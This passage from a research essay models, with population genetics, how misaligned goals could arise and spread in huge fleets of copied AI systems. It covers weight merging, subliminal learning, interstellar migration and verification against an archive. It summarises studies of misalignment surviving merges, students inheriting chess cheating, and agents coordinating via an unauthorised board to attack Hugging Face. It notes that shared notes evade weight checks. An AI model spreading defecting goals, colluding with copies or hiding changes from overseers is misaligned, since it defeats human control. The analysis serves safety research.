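The same methods would produce trustworthy police. Operators could test one saved emulation exhaustively by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software, then make as many copies as they needed. Shulman imagines up to as many police copies as other residents, with each police copy soon replaced by a fresh one from the saved state. He warns that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

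For rival powers that don't trust each other's police, he proposes joint teams with members from each lineage. Every member could raise an alarm independently, and messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. This would also protect a fleet against corrupt inspectors, since a defector would have to get past members of every lineage. A fleet of identical copies couldn't form such teams, though, because it has only one lineage.

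The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubts that sharing values is as easy as Shulman assumes. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he questions whether a mind's values are stored in a separate file. If the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He points out that small-scale systems such as organisms and firms enforce a good deal of loyalty, but species and nations achieve much less.

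Hanson also thinks that constant replacement from one saved state would hold back innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He adds that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the benefits of coordination without shared values. An emulation could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

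Hanson's examples of weak loyalty on large scales come from systems that can't copy a mind exactly, so they are poor evidence about a fleet of identical files, where comparing weights reveals any divergence with little computation. His argument about specialisation is stronger because it applies to any fleet whose copies learn different jobs. Comparing weights is not enough in such a fleet, and resetting a suspect copy would erase what it had learned.

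## Merging, shared memory and transfer between copies

In the models so far, a copy passes its changes only to its own successors. But AI copies can also pass changes to each other when operators average the weights of several copies, train one copy on another's output, or let copies read each other's notes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AIs to borrow useful changes from one another. Such exchange can combine changes that arose in different copies and spread a trait that the scheduler disfavours.

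### Joining changes and breaking them apart

Geneticists call the reshuffling of changes between individuals *recombination*. If a fleet only duplicates whole files, a defector that needs both a new goal and a way to hide it must acquire both changes in one line of descent. Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) point out in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* that recombination can combine useful changes that arose in different individuals. In a fleet, this could happen if the two changes sit in different blocks of weights and copies sometimes swap blocks.

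Weissman and colleagues calculated in 2010 how such swaps affect the wait for a two-step variant. If r is the chance per generation that a swap separates the two changes, and s is the advantage of a copy with both, then the number of copies with both grows at a rate of only s − r. When r is larger than s, swaps separate the pairs of changes faster than selection can multiply them. But swaps also create such pairs, at a rate proportional to r. Successful pairs therefore arise at a rate proportional to r(s − r), which is highest when r is half of s.

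The next table applies their formulas to a trillion copies, with the values used earlier for tunnelling (an advantage of 0.001 for the full pair and an error rate of 10^-15 per step). The formulas leave out constant factors, so the waiting times are rough estimates.

| Disadvantage of having only one change | No exchange | Rare exchange (r = 0.0005) | Frequent exchange (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
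| None | 2.7 billion years | 430 million years | 2.7 billion years |
| 10^-7 | 270 billion years | 1.7 billion years | 6 × 10^15 years |
| 10^-5 | 27 trillion years | 1.1 trillion years | About 10^43,000 years |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^17 years | 5.5 × 10^17 years | Practically never |

Rare exchange helps defectors most when a single change is slightly harmful. Selection then keeps lines with only one change small, and a small line is more likely to meet a copy with the other change than to acquire that change by a new error. If a single change is very harmful, lines carrying the two different changes rarely exist at the same time, so exchange only breaks up the rare successful pair of changes.

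With frequent exchange, a pair of changes stays together for only a couple of days. Each change then usually ends up in a copy without the other, which puts that copy at a disadvantage d. A takeover can begin only once each change has reached a share of about d/s, because only then are both common enough to keep meeting again. If d is 10^-5, that share is 1 percent of the fleet, and both changes would have to reach it by drift, against selection. This multiplies the wait by roughly e^(Nd²/s), so a larger fleet is safer with frequent exchange, whereas without exchange it crosses the valley sooner.

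The effects are milder in smaller populations. In one case that Weissman and colleagues checked by simulation, with 100 million individuals, the best rate of exchange shortened the wait about 20-fold and frequent exchange lengthened it about 200-fold. But frequent exchange gives no protection against a defection that needs only one change, because there is no pair of changes to break up.

### Traits that spread at a loss

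Orgel and Crick proposed in *Selfish DNA* (1980) that much of the DNA in higher organisms had spread by making extra copies of itself, with little or no effect on the organism. In a paper also titled *Selfish DNA*, Hickey (1982) used a model to show that such DNA can spread through a population even if it seriously harms its carriers.

DNA that harms its carriers can spread in a sexual population because sex gives it access to new family lines. If it copies itself onto the other parent's chromosomes, it can reach all of the offspring instead of half, so it spreads while rare as long as its carriers have more than half the usual number of offspring. Without genetic exchange, it would disappear along with the lines it harmed.

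For the fleet, let c be the proportional loss in copying that a trait causes, and let h be the average number of other copies to which each carrier passes the trait per generation while it is rare. Its effective selection coefficient is then about

s = h − c

so the trait spreads if the transfer rate is greater than the loss in copying.

In the reference case, a disfavoured variant has a c of 0.001. If each carrier also has a 0.2 percent chance per day of passing the goal to another copy, s becomes +0.001, the same as for the favoured variant, and the average wait is again 137 million years. If the daily chance is 10 percent, the wait falls to about 1.6 million years and the sweep takes about 18 months. The scheduler still gives carriers fewer successors during this sweep, but that slows the spread only slightly.

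The formula treats h as constant, but it can vary in real populations. Hatcher (2000) notes in *Persistence of selfish genetic elements* that several selfish elements persist at low, stable frequencies, although standard theory often predicts fixation.

### What averaging does to one copy's change

*Model merging* combines the weights of several models into one set. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) adds that the models are typically fine-tuned versions of the same base. The simplest method has three steps. A program subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. It averages those changes, and then it adds the average back to the base:

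merged weights = base weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change k) / k

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models with a common origin can usually be merged with little loss of performance, whereas models from different bases need their neurons matched up first. All the copies in a fleet descend from one original, so they fall into the first group. Even with a common base, merging can fail when the models' changes conflict, according to *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026).

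If only one of k copies carries a change, averaging their weights leaves 1/k of it in the merged model. If an error doubles a weight from 0.02 to 0.04 in one copy, averaging over more than about 3,000 copies makes the difference too small for float16 to store, and rounding removes it. But if a flipped exponent bit turns the weight into 1,311, averaging over 1,000 copies still leaves it at about 1.3, which could break the merged model. If it did, loading the merged weights into all 1,000 copies would break them too. Using the median of the 1,000 values instead of the mean would avoid this.

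A trait in a model's behaviour doesn't shrink in proportion to the change in its weights. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged adapters that had made two language models broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice. They blended each with either another misaligned adapter or a benign one, and measured how much of the broad misalignment remained (for two misaligned parents, relative to the weighted average of the two):

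| Partner's share of the merge | Misaligned partner, Qwen / Llama | Benign partner, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% / 92% | 78% / 77% |
| 30% | 83% / 88% | 37% / 19% |
| 50% | 95% / 92% | 1% / 0% |

Merging preserves a trait that both parents share, but a trait that only one has can vanish even though half of the change is still in the weights. The harm that the adapter had been trained to do lasted longer than the broad misalignment. In one Qwen model merged with 40 percent of a benign partner, only 10 percent of the broad misalignment remained, but 37 percent of the bad medical advice did. Operators who tested the merged model with general questions might therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

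The merging rule also affects how much misalignment survives a merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called TIES, which keeps the dominant direction when the models' changes conflict. In a test on Qwen with a 10 percent share of a benign partner, TIES left 48 percent of the broad misalignment, while plain averaging left 85 percent.

Averaging seems worse than swapping at assembling a defection from parts. In another test, Zhou and Rodolà merged two adapters, each trained on one of two tasks. A single adapter trained on both tasks could extract secret words with 23.7 percent accuracy, but no merge of the separate adapters exceeded 12.6 percent. However, *AlignMerge* (2025) cites experiments in which merging individually safe models produced a highly misaligned one. Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters, and merging all of a model's weights might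 work differently.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A copy can also acquire a trait from another copy by training on its output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the output is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list, then trained a "student", which was the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from an uninstructed model.

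One of the largest effects appeared when the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump instead of an animal. A Qwen student then named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any preference.

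Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

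Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output tends to move its weights towards the other's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

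A shared base now looks helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests with small Pythia models:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
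| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

They also saw transfer when training all of a model's weights, so Nief and colleagues' result doesn't always hold. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote, sharing the teacher's base model no longer gave a consistent advantage.

More worrying traits can spread this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. Inspectors reading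 the numbers would have found nothing suspicious. The inheritance is inexact, however. Students showed the traits much less often than their teachers, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also strengthen related traits in the student.

The outcome for the fleet depends on the transfer rate, h. If each copy trains every hundred days on the output of one randomly chosen copy, each copy teaches an average of 0.01 others a day. If a fifth of a defector's students pick up its goal, h is 0.002 per day, which outweighs a copying disadvantage of 0.001. If copies instead train on the pooled output of the whole fleet, a lone defector supplies a trillionth of the data and would probably have no noticeable influence.

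### Messages and shared notes

Copies that never train on one another can still influence one another through what they read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a report Greenblatt wrote with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In another case, agents communicated through websites that anyone can edit (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

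The behaviour spread through messages, which agents can read without changing their stored, heritable weights. Deleting the messages would therefore protect later agents, but it would not remove a changed goal from the weights.

The difference becomes less clear if shared notes are permanent and every new copy reads them. If reading a note leads copies to repost it, the note could outlast all of them, even if the scheduler gave fewer successors to copies that followed its advice. Hickey's argument about selfish DNA also applies to such a note. Comparing weights with the archive would never reveal the note, so operators would also have to check the notes or erase them regularly.

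### Exchange that restores the original goal

The same channels can carry the original goal back into copies that have lost it. Suppose operators blend every copy with the archived original each day, so that each new weight is nine parts current and one part original. Any change that isn't renewed shrinks to less than 1 percent of its size in 44 days, far too quickly for a copying advantage of 0.001 to matter. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's tests, merging in a 10 percent share of a strongly aligned partner removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm.

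Exact duplicates don't need blending, because operators can overwrite a damaged copy. Blending is more useful for copies that learn, but it dilutes what they have learned along with any unwanted change. SafeMerge, a method that *AlignMerge* describes, tries to avoid this by reverting only the layers whose changes point away from a safe reference model. It reduced harmful outputs with almost no loss of usefulness.

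Defectors can also regain the original goal by training on loyal copies' output. If b is the chance per generation that a defector does so, the condition for the defecting goal to spread becomes h − b > c. Suppose a fifth of defectors that train on a loyal copy's output regain the original goal, and the same share of loyal copies that train on a defector's output pick up the defecting goal. Then h and b are both 0.002 and cancel out, leaving the defecting goal with its disadvantage of 0.001. Transfer therefore helps a defecting goal only if that goal passes between copies more easily than the original does.

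Operators could tilt the exchange further towards the majority. Suppose each copy compares three randomly chosen copies every day and adopts whichever goal at least two of them have. If defectors hold a share x, their share the next day is

3x² − 2x³

A variant at 1 percent falls to 0.03 percent in a day. But if a faulty release has put a defecting goal on 60 percent of the machines, the same rule raises its share to 65 percent the next day and 72 percent the day after, and soon removes the original goal. A rule that compares copies with the archive instead of with each other doesn't have this weakness.

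## Populations separated by interstellar distances

Copies in one data centre can compare their weights with an archive within seconds, but the same comparison between stars takes years. This section considers an institution that runs a fleet like the reference one, with a trillion copies, around each of many stars. Together the fleets form what biologists call a *metapopulation*, a set of local populations linked by occasional migration. A migrant is a copy sent from one star to another, by ship or radio, that the receiving scheduler then duplicates like any local copy.

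### Wright's island model

In the *island model*, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1931, there are infinitely many populations of N members. In each generation, every population sends a fraction m of its members into a common pool and gets the same number back at random, so Nm migrants arrive. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, explain how this number determines how far neutral variants diverge. For AI copies, the share of the variation that lies between populations is

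FST = 1/(2Nm + 1)

(They write 4Nm, for organisms with two copies of each gene.) With one migrant a day, the share is a third, whether a fleet has a thousand copies or a trillion. With one migrant a year, it is 99.5 percent. Distance delays each migrant by thousands of generations but doesn't change how many arrive per day.

A small flow of migrants could therefore limit how far fleets drift apart in the dispositions nobody tests, but this would happen very slowly. With one migrant a day between trillion-copy fleets, divergence takes about 630 million years to get halfway to its steady level. Whitlock and McCauley also warn that real populations rarely fit the model. For example, neighbouring populations exchange more migrants than distant ones, which leaves larger differences for the same number of migrants.

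### Subdivision and the chance of a takeover

Takeo Maruyama found in 1970 that subdividing a population does not change a favoured variant's chance of fixation. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, states that this holds when the local populations persist and migration between them is symmetric.

Dividing the population among stars delays the takeover without making it less likely. When migrants are rare, the copies at each star are either all loyal or all defecting by the time the next migrant arrives, a case that *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations* describes. In the reference case, a new defecting variant has a 1 in 500 chance of taking over its own star, and every migrant it later sends to a loyal star has the same chance there. A loyal migrant arriving at a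 defecting star has a chance of about 10^(−869 million). A defecting star therefore practically never converts back, and it eventually converts the others.

*Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* proves that when migration is frequent, a randomly placed favoured variant has no better chance of taking over than it would in a single mixed population. The chance is equal only if every population sends out as much as it receives, and is otherwise lower. If 1,000 stars receive copies from one home star and send none back, a variant that arises anywhere else can't spread beyond its own star, but one that takes over the home star will reach all of them.

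Disasters also affect the effective population size (Ne). Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, derived Ne when local populations die out and others resettle the empty sites. Subdivision raises Ne in the standard island model, but they found that it usually lowers Ne. Suppose each of 1,000 stars loses its whole fleet once in a million years on average, and a single file from another star replaces it. With almost no other exchange between stars, Ne is about 1.8 × 10^11 in a population of 10^15 copies.

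That is still far too large for drift to outweigh an advantage of 0.001. But Barton shows that a favoured variant's chance of fixation doesn't simply follow Ne. If λ is the daily chance that a star loses its fleet, his formula for rare migration becomes, for large fleets of AI copies,

P = 2s / (1 + λ/(2sNm))

If each star receives one migrant every 100,000 years, a defecting star sends out about ten migrants before disaster strikes. Each migrant has a 1 in 500 chance of success, so the variant will probably vanish with the star it took over. Its chance of taking over all 1,000 stars falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 25,000.

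According to *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization*, resettlement has the opposite effect on disfavoured variants, making them more likely to fix. If u is 10^-10, about one copy in ten million is a disfavoured defector at any time. If each new fleet is copied from one randomly chosen running copy, about one new fleet in ten million will consist entirely of defectors.

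### Local sweeps and travelling waves

A successful variant in the reference fleet takes about 150 years to sweep the population at its own star, while a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. If the loyal copies notice the variant when it reaches 1 percent of the fleet and call for help, only copies at stars within about 12 light years can reply before it reaches 99 percent, 25 years later.

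The variant can then spread from star to star. Fisher calculated in 1937 that a favoured variant advances through a spread-out population as a wave with speed

v = 2√(sD)

where D is half the average squared distance, along one direction, that successors move per generation. The formula has no upper limit, but the variant can't outrun the ships or signals that carry it. It also assumes many small steps. Between stars the steps are large, so it is better to add up the time each one takes.

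Suppose the stars are five light years apart, and each fleet sends randomly chosen copies by radio to its neighbours. If fleets send each neighbour a million copies a day, the variant needs about 19 years of growth before one of its migrants succeeds, plus five years for the signal to arrive. If they send only one a year, the variant first takes over the fleet at its own star, and then about 500 years pass before one of its migrants succeeds.

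| Copies sent to each neighbour | Time per step | Wave speed, as a share of light speed | Time to cross the Galaxy | Typical time before a given star loses the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million a day | 24 years | 21% | 480,000 years | 1,200 years |
| One a year | 560 years | 0.9% | 11 million years | 12,000 years |
| None | – | – | Never | 137 million years |

The last column assumes a fleet at every star in the Galaxy, of which there are about 250 billion according to Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. Among that many fleets, a successful variant arises somewhere every five hours. After t years, the expected number of waves that could have reached a given star is

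(π/3) × ρ × r × v³ × t⁴

where ρ is the number of stars per cubic light year (0.008 here) and r is the number of takeovers per star per year. The typical time is when this number reaches one.

Even one migrant a year cuts the time the original goal survives by a factor of about ten thousand, because each star is exposed to variants from thousands of others. Many different defecting goals would start spreading before any of them had gone far, so the Galaxy would end up divided among them.

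But a radio warning would travel faster than the variant spreads. With a million migrants a day, a loyal copy's message would reach a star 100 light years away about 300 years before the variant did. The population there could use that time to stop accepting foreign copies.

### Regions that can never exchange signals

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no signal or ship will ever be able to travel between some of the regions that settlers could reach from here. A variant that arises in one of these regions can't spread to the others. No variant can become fixed across all of them unless the founders already carried it, so it makes more sense to ask what share of the regions keeps the original goal.

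Isolation also makes each region a backup for the rest. With the reference values, a single isolated fleet has about a 0.07 percent chance of keeping its goal for a billion years. Among 1,000 isolated fleets, the chance that at least one keeps it is about even. But that fleet could restore the others only if they were close enough to communicate.

### Drift at an expanding edge

The discussion so far applies to stars that are already settled. While settlement is still spreading, the few copies at the edge are the ancestors of all the copies that will later settle beyond it.

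Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, showed how strong drift can be at an expanding frontier. They mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in fluorescent colour and let the mixture grow outwards on a plate. Although the colony was very large and neither colour had an advantage, it separated into single-coloured sectors because of chance in a thin band of pioneers at the edge. *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* gives the width of that band as about 30 micrometres.

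*Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) models the boundaries between sectors as random walks. When two boundaries meet, the sector between them loses contact with the edge and stops expanding. Along a straight edge, one sector eventually occupies the whole edge. Around a circular colony, several sectors survive because the growing circumference moves the boundaries apart. Settlement spreading outwards from one star would resemble the circular case, but its edge would be a surface instead of a line, so the strength of drift may differ from that in these colonies.

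The model also covers variants that affect growth. A favoured variant forms a widening sector, while a harmful one can "surf" on the edge and become unusually common before it falls behind. Selection removes harmful changes poorly at the edge, so the error threshold can be much lower there than in a mixed population.

Animals show similar effects. Human genetic diversity falls almost linearly with distance from Africa, which Hallatschek and Nelson mention as a probable trace of our ancestors' migration. Selection at the edge of an expanding population can also favor speed. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that cane toads at the front of their invasion of Australia had longer legs than toads in long-settled areas, and that the front had sped up about fivefold since the toads arrived.

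### Hanson's race for the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies the same idea to interstellar settlement. In its model, each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards empty stars. Hanson argues that the leading edge will eventually belong to the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed.

Suppose a colony starts with one seed and can double its number of seeds every ten years. The seeds fly 100 light years at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. A colony that waits 200 years before launching sends about a million seeds and settles 1,000 stars, while one that waits 100 years sends about 1,000 and settles one star. But the lineage that waits 100 years at each colony advances 100 light years every 300 years instead of every 400, so it reaches the empty stars first. More generally, a lineage at the front with more than one surviving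 seed per colony could give up some of that growth to move faster, so Hanson concludes that an average of one seed per colony survives at the very front.

At the frontier, settlers who care only about moving on would therefore outcompete settlers who want to stay and build something. This requires that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies decide for themselves, and that nobody enforces claims to empty stars. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the main uncertainty is how strongly our descendants will coordinate during a crucial era.

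In March 1998, Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model. We think Dai's question is very important for the fleet, because most settled stars will eventually be far behind the borders, where speed may matter little.

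### Settlement in two or three steps

Armstrong and Sandberg object that Hanson's colonization race needs many generations of colonies. Hanson's seeds fly past many stars before landing, but his wave must still continue long enough for selection to act on the settlers. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a single star could launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy, which means about 116 million galaxies for probes traveling at half the speed of light. Even their most demanding design would need only about six hours of the Sun's energy output. On arrival, each probe would build a launch system and send probes to the stars of its galaxy almost simultaneously. Nearly every settlement would then be only two or three copying steps from the original.

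The chance that a line's goal changes depends heavily on the number of foundings. If one founding in 10,000 introduces an unnoticed change of goal, a line that crosses the Galaxy in 20,000 hops of five light years has an 86 percent chance of at least one change. With only three foundings, the chance is 0.03 percent.

A small number of founders isn't dangerous if they are verified copies of the archive. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond that stores bits as two kinds of carbon atom. One gram could hold about three billion copies of a two-terabyte file, so a probe could carry many redundant copies and check them on arrival. But at the memory error rate Finnveden used, an unrepaired bit would flip about five times in a billion years, and majority voting on arrival could not recover it. Long journeys therefore need either much more stable storage or repairs on the way.

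Even when settlement takes few steps, many generations of copies follow, because a settled fleet still replaces its copies daily and can produce defectors of its own. *Space races*, a follow-up to the long-jump model, adds that the model isn't optimised for speed, so competing settlers might choose different strategies.

### What each fleet lets in

A defecting variant can spread between settled stars only if schedulers at the destination duplicate copies that arrive from other stars. Hanson's colonization race can occur without this exchange, but only if independent colonies repeatedly found further colonies. The case for stability depends on settlers being copied directly from a verified archive and on fleets afterwards running only files that match it.

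Fleets that follow this rule can still exchange news and scientific results, although messages can also change what copies do. Updates are harder to handle, because if the fleet at every star installs new weights from home, a single bad release reaches all of them and they no longer work as independent backups. The institution could let each fleet test an update for a century before passing it on, but the most distant fleets would then fall far behind.

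An admission rule also can't stop defectors that leave to settle empty stars. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group leaving fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe could never be caught. They suggest that a civilisation determined to prevent this would first have to send "police probes" to most of the universe. The institution would then rely on the probes to keep their goals unchanged for billions of years.
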